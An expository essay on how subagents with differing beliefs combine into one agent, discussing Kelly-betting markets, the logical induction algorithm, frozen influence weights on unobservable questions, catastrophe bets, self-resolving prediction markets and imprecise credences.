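*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) models a mixture of careful traders and traders who rely on emotion and rules of thumb. Each type grows according to its payoff, which depends on how common the other type is. Careful traders profit from the mispricing the others create, while the others benefit because careful traders keep prices close to fair value and are always willing to trade.

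If x is the share of careful traders, the model gives them a payoff of a + b(1 − x) − κ_R and the others c + dx − κ_N. Here a and c are basic payoffs, b and d measure how much each type gains from the other, and the κ terms are costs. Equal payoffs give

x = (a + b − c − κ_R + κ_N) / (b + d)

If b + d is positive and this value is between 0 and 1, the mixture converges to it from any starting point that includes both types. In Zhang's example, a, b and c are 1, d is 0.6, and careful trading costs 0.4 while the alternative is free. The share of careful traders then settles at 37.5%. Lowering the cost of careful trading raises that share, but careful traders take over only if their method costs at least 0.6 less than the alternative. If each type instead harms the other, 37.5% can become a tipping point, above which the careful traders take over and below which they die out.

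The model assumes these payoffs instead of deriving them from bets and prices, so it is weak evidence that traders coexist for this reason. But it suggests a possibility that the betting models leave out, which is that a slow, careful part of an agent and a quick, crude part could each be more successful because the other exists. Neither would then eliminate the other, even if one always predicted better.

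### Whether to keep inaccurate traders

Lasting disagreement among subagents can also improve the agent's forecasts. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2014), Kets, Pennock and colleagues simulated two traders who gave an event probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, when the true probability was 0.6. With full Kelly bets, the second trader ended up with all the money and the price went to 0.8. When both staked only a hundredth of the Kelly amount, both survived. On average they held about 40% and 60% of the money, and the price averaged 0.6, the true probability.

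Suppose the second trader has nearly all the money, so the price is close to 0.8. At full Kelly, the first trader stakes 62.5% of its wealth against the event. This multiplies its wealth by 3.5 if the event doesn't happen and by 0.375 if it does. Its expected wealth rises by more than 60% per round, but the expected logarithm of its wealth falls by 0.09, so it is almost certain to be ruined. If it stakes less than about 85% of the Kelly amount, its wealth tends to grow, and with much smaller stakes the danger of ruin nearly disappears.

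When stakes are small, money therefore flows to the first trader if the price is above 0.6 and to the second if it is below, which keeps pulling the price back towards the true probability. Kets and colleagues conjecture that the average price tends to the true probability as the stakes shrink, and their simulations support this. They got similar results with traders who bet less because they were more risk averse. These results don't contradict Blume and Easley's theorem, because the traders don't plan their saving. They reinvest everything and consider only the current round when choosing a bet.

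So a designer has some reason to want a spread of beliefs among the parts, but only if their errors lie on both sides of the truth. If the beliefs were 0.3 and 0.5, both below the truth, the second trader would end up with all the wealth however small the stakes, and the price would go to 0.5. Small stakes also make the price slower to correct. At a hundredth of the Kelly stake, it takes about 280 rounds to halve a small gap between the price and the truth, after which the price typically stays within about 0.02 of the truth. At a tenth, it takes about 28 rounds, but the price then typically strays by about 0.05.

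The designer would probably have to enforce the limit, because a trader that trusts its own opinion will want larger stakes even though they would ruin it. At a price of 0.6, the trader that believes the probability is 0.8 expects full Kelly betting to raise the logarithm of its wealth by 0.09 per round, but it would actually lower it by 0.10.

It may be simpler to add the missing opinions. If 11 traders with beliefs from 0.3 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05 made full Kelly bets, the one at 0.6 would win. By the regret bound for Kelly markets, the price's total log score would trail that trader's by at most ln 11, or about 2.4, however many rounds they played. This is better than keeping two wrong traders in the market, at least when the truth is stable and there are few enough blends of opinion to include them all. With 50 elaborate models of the world, there would be far too many blends to run,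 and small stakes would balance the models' errors with less computation.

If the parts also want different things, small stakes not only protect the quality of the forecast but also let a part that predicts badly keep more of its say over what the agent pursues. Someone who doubts that Alice deserves more cake for guessing its colour correctly could reasonably count this as an advantage, even where it makes the forecasts worse.

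## Logical induction: a market of traders that yields precise credences

So far, the traders have bet on events like rain, which everyone can observe afterwards. Subagents can also disagree about questions they could settle by thinking, such as whether a long calculation will end in an even number. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market for such questions. Its prices converge to a single probability distribution over every statement in a formal language, including statements that can be neither proved nor disproved. But the distribution depends on how much weight the market gives each trader, so two markets that differ only in these weights can converge to different distributions.

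### Uncertainty about mathematics

Someone who has never calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7, but this violates the laws of probability. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The digits of π follow from basic arithmetic, so anyone who is certain of basic arithmetic must give the claim a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also make a sure profit from anyone who offers bets at 10%. To be safe from every such guaranteed loss, called a Dutch book, a reasoner would have to know all the consequences of what it already knows.

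Computer programs can face the same difficulty with each other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers a program that can read another program's source code and has to judge whether the other will cooperate before finding a proof either way. Levine presents logical induction as one way the program could assign a probability.

Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the ban on Dutch books, requiring only that nobody can exploit the reasoner with a strategy that a computer could work out in a reasonable time. Their market extends the one Beygelzimer and colleagues studied, in which Kelly bettors set the price of an event. In the extended market, the traders are the subagents, and the price of a statement is the composite agent's credence in it.

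### Traders and exploitation

Every day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence in the language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy is a formula that takes all the prices so far, including that day's, and gives how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Since φ and "not not φ" mean the same thing, one simple strategy buys the cheaper of the two and sells the other, in proportion to the difference in price.

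The program must be efficient, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The number of shares it trades must also depend continuously on the prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in trading. Without this rule, there might be no workable price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought a share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price would be right every time, and no price would stop it from trading. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between. With one such sentence for each day, a market that meets the criterion below sets prices that tend to 50 cents, and they get so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side they will fall on.

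Some sentences may never be settled, so the definition of exploitation has to value shares that never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues do this with plausible worlds. A plausible world on day n labels every sentence true or false, follows the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with everything on the prover's list. A trader's net worth can differ between plausible worlds. The trader exploits the market if its net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and all the worlds plausible on each day. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

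Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and from then on gains 50 cents a day for certain, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose it buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. If the prover then shows that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if nobody ever finds out which one. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this market with a simpler one in which shares pay out only when a proof appears. Prices in the simpler market would measure whether a sentence is provable, so a sentence and its negation could both be worth nothing. When shares are instead valued by their worth in plausible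 worlds, the two prices must add up to $1 in the long run.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm starts with a list that includes every efficient trader. It makes the list by going through all pairs of a program and a time limit. If a program hasn't produced a valid strategy when its time runs out, that trader makes no trade that day. Trader number k starts trading on day k, so the algorithm handles only finitely many traders on any day.

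Some traders take larger and larger risks, and their losses could hide another trader's gains. The algorithm therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's trades whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a copy with a large enough budget makes the same trades as the original.

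The algorithm then combines all the copies into one large trader, multiplying the trades of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can lose at most $2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over every k and b. If any one copy could gain without limit, so could the combined trader, because it receives a fixed fraction of that copy's gains and loses at most $2 on the other copies. The algorithm therefore only needs to find prices that the combined trader can't exploit.

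These prices can be found with a rule that adjusts any set of prices for the sentences the combined trader might trade that day. The rule raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, but keeps every price between 0 and 1. The rule is continuous because the trading strategies are. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, so the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only those that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world.

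The algorithm searches through rational numbers until it finds prices so close to a fixed point that the combined trader's trades on day n can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. The combined trader's total gains therefore always stay below $1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, uses a related construction for ordinary assets. Given the program of any trader that always reports an exact position, Svozil computes a path of prices that moves against each position after the trader takes it, so every position loses money. The logical induction algorithm can't choose which sentences are true, so it looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. It also has to defeat every efficient trader at once, whereas Svozil's path is built against one trader and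 a different trader may profit on it.

### Two traders and one sentence

Suppose there are only two traders and one sentence, with price p. The first trader always holds 0.8 − p shares, and the second always holds 0.3 − p, where a negative number means that it has sold shares. Neither can lose as much as $1, so the budgets make no difference, and the copies of each trader all act alike. Their weights add up to 1/2 for the first trader and 1/4 for the second. The combined trader therefore wants to hold

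½(0.8 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0.475 − 0.75p

shares. This is zero at a price of about 63 cents. At that price the first trader buys 1/6 of a share and the second sells 1/3 of a share. After weighting, both amounts are 1/12, so they cancel.

In this case, repeating the price adjustment leads to the fixed point. If the price starts at 50 cents, the combined trader would buy 0.1 shares, which raises the price to 60 cents. The next adjustments raise it to 62.5 and then 63.1 cents. With other strategies the price could cycle without settling, so the algorithm searches for a fixed point instead of repeating the adjustment.

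Now suppose the sentence is Euclid's parallel postulate, which says that through any point not on a given line there is exactly one line parallel to it. A prover that starts from Euclid's other four postulates will never prove or refute this one, so it is called undecidable from those four. The two traders keep their shares, and the price stays at 63 cents. If the second trader had been first on the list, the weights would have been swapped and the price would have stayed at about 47 cents.

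### Why the prices converge to a probability distribution

The full algorithm includes every efficient trader, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove its properties by describing a trader that would exploit any market that lacked them. Suppose the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high. It would gain at least 20 cents on every swing and never have more than 40 cents at risk. It would have to buy and sell gradually to keep its strategy continuous, but it would still gain on every swing. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, so the price of every sentence converges.

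The limiting prices also form a probability distribution over all consistent worlds. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that numbers assigned to sentences do this if they meet three conditions: provable sentences get 1, refutable ones get 0, and if two sentences φ and ψ can't both be true, the number for "φ or ψ" is the sum of their numbers. If the limiting prices broke the third condition by 5 cents, a trader could wait for the proof that φ and ψ can't both be true, then compare the price of "φ or ψ" with the combined price of φ and ψ. By buying the underpriced side and selling the other, it would make almost 5 cents a day without risk. Similar traders enforce the other two conditions. According to *Market Logic I*, classical probability emerges only because the traders can bet on every combination of sentences built with "and", "or" and "not".

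A logical inductor also learns patterns before the prover can confirm them. If a program can quickly write down a series of theorems whose proofs take ever longer to find, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1. If no efficient method can predict a series of distant digits of π, the price of the claim that the nth digit in the series is a 7 tends to 10 cents.

The market also resembles a Bayesian in how its prices change. In the long run, a sentence's current price matches its expected later price, as calculated from the market's current prices, so those prices don't imply an expected rise or fall. Dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ, for every φ, gives the prices of a logical inductor that has ψ as an extra axiom.

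### The prices of undecidable sentences

The most important result for a shared prior is that the prices of undecidable sentences also converge, to limits strictly between 0 and 1.

The limit can't be 0 because a trader with $1 could then exploit the market. Suppose it buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1, but if the price tended to zero, the number of shares it held would grow without limit. The prover never refutes the sentence, so there is always a plausible world in which every share is worth $1, and the trader's net worth in such worlds would have no upper limit. The definition of exploitation counts this gain even though nobody will ever pay it. Similarly, a trader that sells shares as the price rises shows that the limit can't be 1.

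A well-known example is the consistency of the standard axioms of arithmetic, which the axioms can't prove if they are consistent. Suppose a computable function sets how long a search for a contradiction runs on day n. In a logical inductor that uses these axioms, the price of "the day-n search will fail" approaches $1 as n grows, however fast the function grows. But the price of "the axioms are consistent" stays below $1, even in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that no computable method can both have coherent probabilities in the limit and always approach certainty about a general claim as it checks more and more of the cases.

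Undecidable sentences can also be about events outside mathematics. Suppose the language includes symbols for the results of future coin tosses, and the axioms don't mention them. The limiting prices then work as a prior over the results. They give every finite sequence of results at least a fixed fraction of the probability it would get from a universal semimeasure, an idealised predictor that combines all computable predictions and favours simple ones. The prover could also receive observations, such as webcam data, and the market would learn to predict them.

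### What the market does not require of its traders

The market has a single price for each sentence on each day, so trading replaces an imprecise credence with a precise one, as it did for the committee whose members could veto bets on rain.

However, the daily prices needn't form a probability distribution. On day 17, a logical inductor might price ψ at 1 cent and "φ and ψ" at 12 cents, although the conjunction can't be more probable than ψ. Each day, the algorithm also prices all but finitely many sentences at zero, so a sentence and its negation can both have a price of zero. The composite agent has precise credences from the start, but a single coherent prior only in the limit.

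The traders also don't need priors. Unlike a Kelly bettor, the trader that compares φ with "not not φ" has no opinion about φ and may not even represent what φ means. It only corrects one kind of inconsistency. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is an important reason the method works, since each trader can contribute one small piece of knowledge without a view of the whole world. Because traders can lack priors, the limiting distribution isn't in general a mixture of the traders' priors.

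The traders don't come to agree, either. The two in the example keep their different formulas however long the market runs. If the price fell to 50 cents, the first would buy more shares and the second would still want to have sold some. The price stops moving because their trades cancel or because some traders have run out of money, and neither changes what any trader would do at a different price.

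### Two markets that never agree

In the full market, the other traders eventually correct any effect of the weights on sentences that the prover can prove or refute, because every logical inductor gives provable sentences a limiting price of 1 and refutable sentences a limiting price of 0. But the weights can permanently set the price of an undecidable sentence, as the limits on gains and losses in the algorithm show.

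We can start with the original list of traders, who together can lose at most $2, and give a large extra weight to a trader that tries to keep the price of the parallel postulate at 80 cents. When the price is p dollars, this trader holds 1,500 × (0.8 − p) shares. It can lose at most $480, so the combined trader's losses are still limited and the market is still a logical inductor.

Suppose the price fell to 70 cents. The added trader would hold 150 shares, bought for an average of at most 75 cents each. In plausible worlds where the postulate is true, it would have gained at least 150 × $0.25 = $37.50. But the algorithm keeps the combined gains of all the traders below $1 in every world, and the others can't have lost more than $2, so the added trader can't have gained more than $3. The price can therefore never fall to 70 cents. The same reasoning rules out every price more than one cent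 away from 80 cents, on any day.

If the added trader instead aims for 20 cents, the price stays within one cent of 20. The two markets use the same theorem prover and the same algorithm, and no efficient trader can exploit either of them. Yet one always assigns the parallel postulate about four times the probability that the other does. If the postulate had been refutable, the other traders in the first market would have taken the added trader's money and driven the price to zero, but they have no way to show that 80 cents is wrong.

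The weights don't completely determine the prices. If some traders buy more when the price rises, there may be several fixed points, and the algorithm uses whichever suitable prices its search finds first.

This resembles the role of starting wealth in a Kelly market. There, the results of repeated bets could gradually outweigh the starting shares, but a bet on an undecidable sentence is never resolved. A composite agent that works like a logical inductor will therefore settle on one prior, but another agent with the same subagents and different weights could settle on a different one, and the risk of exploitation gives neither a reason to change.

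### Running time and slow convergence

The inventors don't recommend the algorithm for practical use. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by the same group, calls logical induction a partial solution. The algorithm tries every possible trader, searches for prices by brute force, and cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to ideal theories of prediction that nobody can run but that resemble practical methods for combining the advice of many experts. They suggest trying a limited version with simple traders, a narrow subject and an approximate search for prices.

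A faster computer wouldn't remove the problem of slow convergence. Suppose a program could calculate a day after which the price of any given provable sentence would stay above 99 cents, and do the same for 99.9 cents and every higher level below $1. Anyone could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price is at or below one of these levels after the calculated day. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence tends to something below $1. But logicians have shown that no general method can tell which sentences are provable in a consistent theory that can describe computer programs, so no program can calculate these days for a logical inductor over such a theory.

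The criterion also doesn't restrict prices on any particular day. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor. A composite agent could therefore meet the criterion and still have terrible credences for as long as it operates.

The algorithm guarantees more than the criterion requires. The combined trader gains less than $1 and can lose at most $2 on all the other copies, so trader k with a budget of b dollars gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a budget of $1, this limit is $12 for the first trader but about $6.3 million for the twentieth. If the twentieth trader gained 20 cents from each swing in a price, the limit would allow more than 31 million swings. If it instead doubled its money each time, it could do so only 22 times. How soon the market corrects a mistake therefore depends on how early the list includes a trader that can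 spot it, and on how much that trader bets.

A composite agent with few subagents could avoid most of this cost. If it had 100 subagents with equal weights and budgets of $1 each, then by the same calculation none of them could gain more than $100. But this guarantee would cover only those 100 strategies, so an outsider with a different one might still exploit the agent.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) takes a similarly limited approach to language models. It treats a model's probabilities for a finite set of propositions with known logical relations as prices, and measures how large a profit traders from restricted classes could guarantee themselves with a portfolio of limited size. One requirement is that the model give a proposition the same probability regardless of wording. If a model gave a claim 70% in English and 60% in French, a trader could sell half a share at the first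 price and buy half a share at the second, for a certain profit of 5 cents. The test applies to the model's current probabilities, not to what would happen in the limit. But any coherent set of probabilities would pass, so the test doesn't single out one prior either.

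## Disagreements on which no bet pays out

One logical inductor can price the parallel postulate at 80 cents forever while another prices it at 20, because no proof will ever settle the bet. Subagents can also disagree forever about ordinary questions of fact if they agree about everything the agent will ever observe, because no observation can then shift influence between them.

### Why the weights stay put

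Suppose Ana and Ben also run the village museum, which collects letters about a medieval lord who died suddenly. Either someone poisoned him or he died of a fever. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that he was poisoned, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. Both expect 70% of newly found letters to mention his death, whichever way he died.

Under either hypothesis, a particular run of ten letters in which seven mention the death has a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022. Ana gives this run a probability of 0.9 × 0.0022 + 0.1 × 0.0022, and Ben gives it 0.2 × 0.0022 + 0.8 × 0.0022, so both give it 0.0022. If Ana and Ben had equal influence before the letters arrived, they still do under the weight-shifting rule in *Servant of Many Masters*.

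In general, let x be everything the agent observes and u something it never observes. The rule uses only P_A(x) and P_B(x), so if these are equal for every possible x, the weights stay at w_A and w_B forever. The agent's probability for u is then

w_A × P_A(u | x) + w_B × P_B(u | x)

with the starting weights. With equal weights, the museum's probability of poisoning is 0.55, and it stays there however many letters turn up. If Ana had started with a tenth of the influence, it would have stayed at 0.27.

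The weights can also change very slowly. Suppose a certain detail would appear in 71% of letters if someone poisoned the lord and in 70% if he had a fever. The evidence would typically need about 19,000 letters to favour the true explanation by 100 to 1. The total shift in influence would also be limited. If someone did poison the lord, the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's would rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in the long run, and by then they would agree about the poisoning.

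Economists run into the same problem when several versions of a model predict the same data. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, split a prior into a part that data can revise and a part that it can't. If φ stands for whatever determines the distribution of the data, then

P(u | data) = sum over φ of P(u | φ) × P(φ | data)

Data can revise the second factor of the prior but never the first. In an application to monetary policy, the results of models that assumed only the direction of certain effects depended largely on the first factor.

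### Questions that never settle

The lord's death is an extreme case, since no letter could help. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, and describes several other reasons why an answer might never arrive in a useful form.

Some disagreements are settled too late for a bet to help. A bet on how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 can't shift influence over decisions that an agent makes this year. This is less of a problem if there is some chance of an early answer. Lehmann points out that a scoring rule that rewards honesty still does so if the scorer checks the answer only some of the time. For example, a researcher could ask for forecasts of whether ten studies will replicate, and then repeat only one. Similarly, subagents could agree to cancel a bet unless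 the answer arrives in time, and raise the stakes to compensate.

Other questions concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If the museum raises its entry fee, nobody will see how many visitors it would have had that year at the old price. The museum could vary the fee at random from week to week and let Ana and Ben bet on the average difference. Without random choices, such bets can mislead. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, give the example of a market that forecasts death rates with and without a health measure. It might predict more deaths with the measure even if the measure works, because politicians may adopt it only when many people are dying. Randomising avoids this, but it measures only an average effect, not what would have happened on one particular occasion.

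Moral disagreements may have no observable consequences. Suppose Ana thinks the museum ought to return a portrait to the lord's descendants and Ben thinks it has no such duty. If both expect the same letters, visitors and lawsuits whichever of them is right, their weights won't change. They could bet on what most philosophers will think in 50 years, but only if both accept that as a test. If they just want different things, there is no question for a bet to settle.

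### Bets on catastrophe

A catastrophe may be easy to observe, but the winner can't enjoy the winnings. Suppose a pessimist thinks the world will end within ten years with probability d. The pessimist would lose s dollars if it survives and win z dollars if it ends, when each dollar would be worth v. The expected gain is

d × v × z − (1 − d) × s

If money is worthless after the end of the world, v is zero and only the second term remains. The bet then has a negative expected value for any positive s, however large the prize, unless the pessimist is completely certain. Someone who is 99% sure of disaster should still refuse to stake a dollar to win a trillion. The same is true if the prize is influence over an agent that will no longer exist.

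In a milder example from Lehmann, a firm asks an adviser for the probability that it will go bankrupt next quarter, but pays for accuracy only after the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the adviser earns the most by reporting zero, whatever the real risk.

The usual solution is to pay the pessimist in advance. Econlib (2012), an economics site, suggested that someone who predicts doom should ask a person who disagrees for a dollar today. If the prediction is wrong, the pessimist later returns the dollar with the normal rate of return and a little extra. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes making such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy the world. Yudkowsky wins if no biological humans are left on the Earth's surface on January 1, 2030.

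If a dollar now is worth the same to both sides as a dollar in ten years, a pessimist who thinks the chance of disaster is 50% will promise to repay up to $2 for each dollar received. An optimist who thinks it is 1% will accept anything above about $1.01. In a comment at Econlib (2017), the economist Scott Sumner objected that, apart from the publicity, this is just a loan, since a mortgage would also go unrepaid if the world ended. If the pessimist can borrow from a bank at 5% a year, they won't promise the optimist more than $1.63 per dollar, however likely they think disaster is. The terms of the bet may therefore depend more on interest rates than on either side's beliefs.

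Sumner's objection matters less inside an agent, because a subagent can't borrow influence from a bank. The rule in *Servant of Many Masters* already produces a bet of this kind. Suppose the 50% pessimist and the 1% optimist start with equal weights. If the world survives the ten years, the rule multiplies the pessimist's weight by 0.5 and the optimist's by 0.99, which leaves the pessimist with about a third of the influence. For the two to have equal influence at that point, the pessimist would have to start with about two thirds of the weight. The pessimist can therefore give up later influence in exchange for more influence now.

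This helps only if the pessimist has some use for influence now and will give it up later. It also can't reward the pessimist for being right, because the optimist has gained whenever the agent still exists to see the result.

### Proxies and later prices

Subagents could instead bet on something related that they can observe. Suppose A thinks fusion is 60% likely to succeed, meaning that it will be a major energy source in 2100, and B thinks it is 20% likely. Both think a company is 80% likely to reach a milestone by 2030 if fusion is going to succeed, and 30% likely if it isn't. A's probability for the milestone is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%, and B's is 40%. If they start with equal weight and a company reaches the milestone, A's weight rises to 60%. A's probability that fusion will succeed rises to 80% and B's to 40%, so the agent's probability, which is their weighted average,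 rises from 40% to 64%.

A and B need no special arrangement here, because they already disagree about something they will observe. A proxy can't unfreeze weights that are exactly frozen. Ana and Ben expect to see the same letters and the same everything else, so they have nothing to bet on.

Subagents may also disagree about what a proxy means. Suppose B thinks the milestone is 60% likely whether or not fusion succeeds. Then A and B make the same forecast for 2030, and no influence moves between them when a company reaches the milestone. A's probability of success still rises to 0.8, while B's stays at 0.2. They now disagree more, and can't find out until 2100 which one read the milestone correctly.

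Choice-matching, one of the methods in Lehmann's review, relies on the same link between questions. Each person answers an uncheckable question and a checkable one, and people who give the same answer to the first are grouped together. They earn rewards for their own accuracy on the checkable question and for their group's. Someone sceptical about fusion in 2100 should therefore want to be grouped with the other sceptics, because they probably make similar forecasts for 2030. Lehmann describes a trial in Warsaw that paired a question about how much people would pay for solar panels with a decision about how much to donate to reforestation. In a survey, only 54% of participants expected the two answers to rise together, and 25% expected one to fall as the other rose.

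A bet on a later price doesn't need a proxy. Ana could buy a ticket that pays $1 if someone poisoned the lord, then sell it next year. But if nobody expects any evidence, she has no reason to expect a higher price next year. Even though she thinks the claim is 90% likely, she won't pay more than 55 cents for the ticket if that's what she expects to resell it for. A price of 20 or 90 cents could last as well if everyone expected it to. Lehmann describes a market that pays out only its own closing price as a bubble with no fundamental value.

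Researchers have used such a rule once, in a market on whether psychology studies would replicate. They settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market's predictions turned out to be correct for 75% of the results, and no participant objected to the settlement. But Lehmann notes that the participants had traded believing that real results would determine their winnings.

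### Self-resolving markets

 Srinivasan and colleagues designed a more sophisticated market, in which people report probabilities one after another. Each person has some private information and sees all the earlier reports. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few people get a flat fee, and the market pays everyone else according to how much they moved the forecast towards the final report. If the previous report was q₀, a person reports q and the final report is r, the payment is

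r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Someone who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 earns about 0.17 if the final report is 0.8 and loses about 0.17 if it is 0.4.

The final report can stand in for the truth because the last person has seen everyone else's report and so knows the most. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. In some other equilibria, everyone gives the same report regardless of what they know, but these pay nothing.

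The proof assumes that everyone's information is independent given the true answer, that each person's information is at least somewhat useful, and that everyone starts with the same prior. Subagents who disagree only in their priors violate the last assumption and have no private information to contribute. Suppose the market is about the lord's death, and the last person is equally likely to share Ana's prior or Ben's. The final report will then be 0.9 or 0.2, with an average of 0.55. The payment rule rewards people for reporting the average they expect, so everyone else does best by reporting 0.55. If nine people in ten shared Ben's prior, everyone else would do best by reporting 0.27. The mixture gives the same numbers with those starting weights, so the market's result reflects only how many participants hold each prior.

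Lehmann concludes that the evidence for methods of this kind is still too weak to recommend them. One of the better results comes from a trial by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people. Participants forecast more accurately when they were paid for predicting the answers of a panel of proven forecasters than when they had no incentive for accuracy. But someone has to choose the panel, and the researchers chose people with good records on questions that had already settled.

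### Influence that spills over

A composite agent also relies on its subagents' past records, because each subagent carries the weight it earned on testable questions over to untestable ones. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weight and also forecast the weather. Ana gives rain a 60% chance each day, Ben gives it 50%, and it rains on 60 days out of 100. Ana's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. The museum's probability that someone poisoned the lord therefore rises from 0.55 to about 0.82, even though there is no new evidence about his death.

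This follows from Bayes' rule if the only possibilities are that Ana is right about everything or that Ben is. The result changes if we add two more subagents, one who agrees with Ana about rain and with Ben about the lord, and one who does the reverse. If all four start with equal weights, 100 days of weather again give 88% of the influence to those who share Ana's view of rain. But they are evenly divided about the lord, so the museum's probability of poisoning stays at 0.55.

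The spillover therefore depends on why the agent's opinions are bundled together. Sometimes there is a good reason. A theory of the Earth's interior that correctly predicts how earthquake waves travel deserves more trust about rock that nobody will ever see, because both claims follow from the same theory. Someone who reasons carefully about one subject may also reason carefully about others. But if Ana inherited one opinion about rain and another about medieval poisoners, her success with the weather is no evidence that she is right about the lord.

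The 2022 *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* offers some evidence about how far forecasting records carry over to questions about long-term risks. It asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) about both the near future and threats to humanity. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

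Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but not on every subject. On four measures of AI progress, experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, and superforecasters assigned 9.7%. Superforecasters were closer on green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while experts expected 0.60 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. If the two groups had been subagents, betting only on AI would have shifted influence to the experts, and betting only on carbon capture would have shifted it to the superforecasters. In each case, the winners' views about human extinction would also have gained influence.

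An agent could limit the spillover by keeping separate accounts, so that winnings from weather bets affect only weather forecasts. But if Ana cares more about the museum than the weather, she would like to use her weather winnings to influence decisions about the museum, and Ben may agree to this because he expects to win the weather bets himself. A Pareto-optimal policy gives each subagent a single weight for everything the agent does, so separate accounts generally prevent some trades that both subagents want. Those trades may still be worth giving up if each subagent's opinions on the two subjects were paired by accident.

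### Two readings of frozen weights

The museum's 0.55 is arguably a perfectly good probability. It obeys the laws of probability, it combines with new evidence by Bayes' rule, and the museum can use it to make decisions. Most priors contain some part that evidence will never correct, so having such a part doesn't by itself make 0.55 defective. There may also be a reason for the starting weights, such as a designer's view of how much to trust each subagent.

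On the other hand, two museums with the same staff and the same letters could hold probabilities of 0.55 and 0.27 forever, because one of them gave Ana less influence at the start. Nothing either museum could find would show that its number was better. A set of probabilities from 0.2 to 0.9 would record what the evidence leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view like this to Isaac Levi, who argued that sets represent disagreement within a group better than a single probability does. Elga argues for precise credences in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, but quotes Levi's claim that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

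In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) develops this defence of imprecise credences. He separates what someone believes from the odds at which they would bet, so a guess they would give under pressure needn't be what they believe. If a set of probabilities fully describes someone's opinion, he sees no clear meaning in weighting its members. Averaging the probabilities would hide that the person had no good reason to choose those weights.

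Giving every member equal weight doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how one describes the possibilities. DiGiovanni uses Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long. The chance that a cube's side is below half a metre is 1/2 if every length is equally likely, but 1/4 if every face area is equally likely.

He also answers the argument that precise forecasts have a good record. He says that record comes mostly from questions that settle within a few years, and there is no direct evidence of how well the skill carries over to the distant future. The tournament results give this reply some support.

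DiGiovanni admits that the ends of a range are arbitrary too, though he thinks a range is less arbitrary than a single number. This is a problem for the museum, because 0.2 and 0.9 are just the opinions of the two people who happen to work there. Giacomini and Kitagawa's method avoids favouring anyone by allowing every opinion that the data can't revise, but for the lord's death that means the whole range from 0 to 1. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard argues that a range this wide conflicts with plausible judgements about which claims deserve more confidence, and that it can prevent learning.

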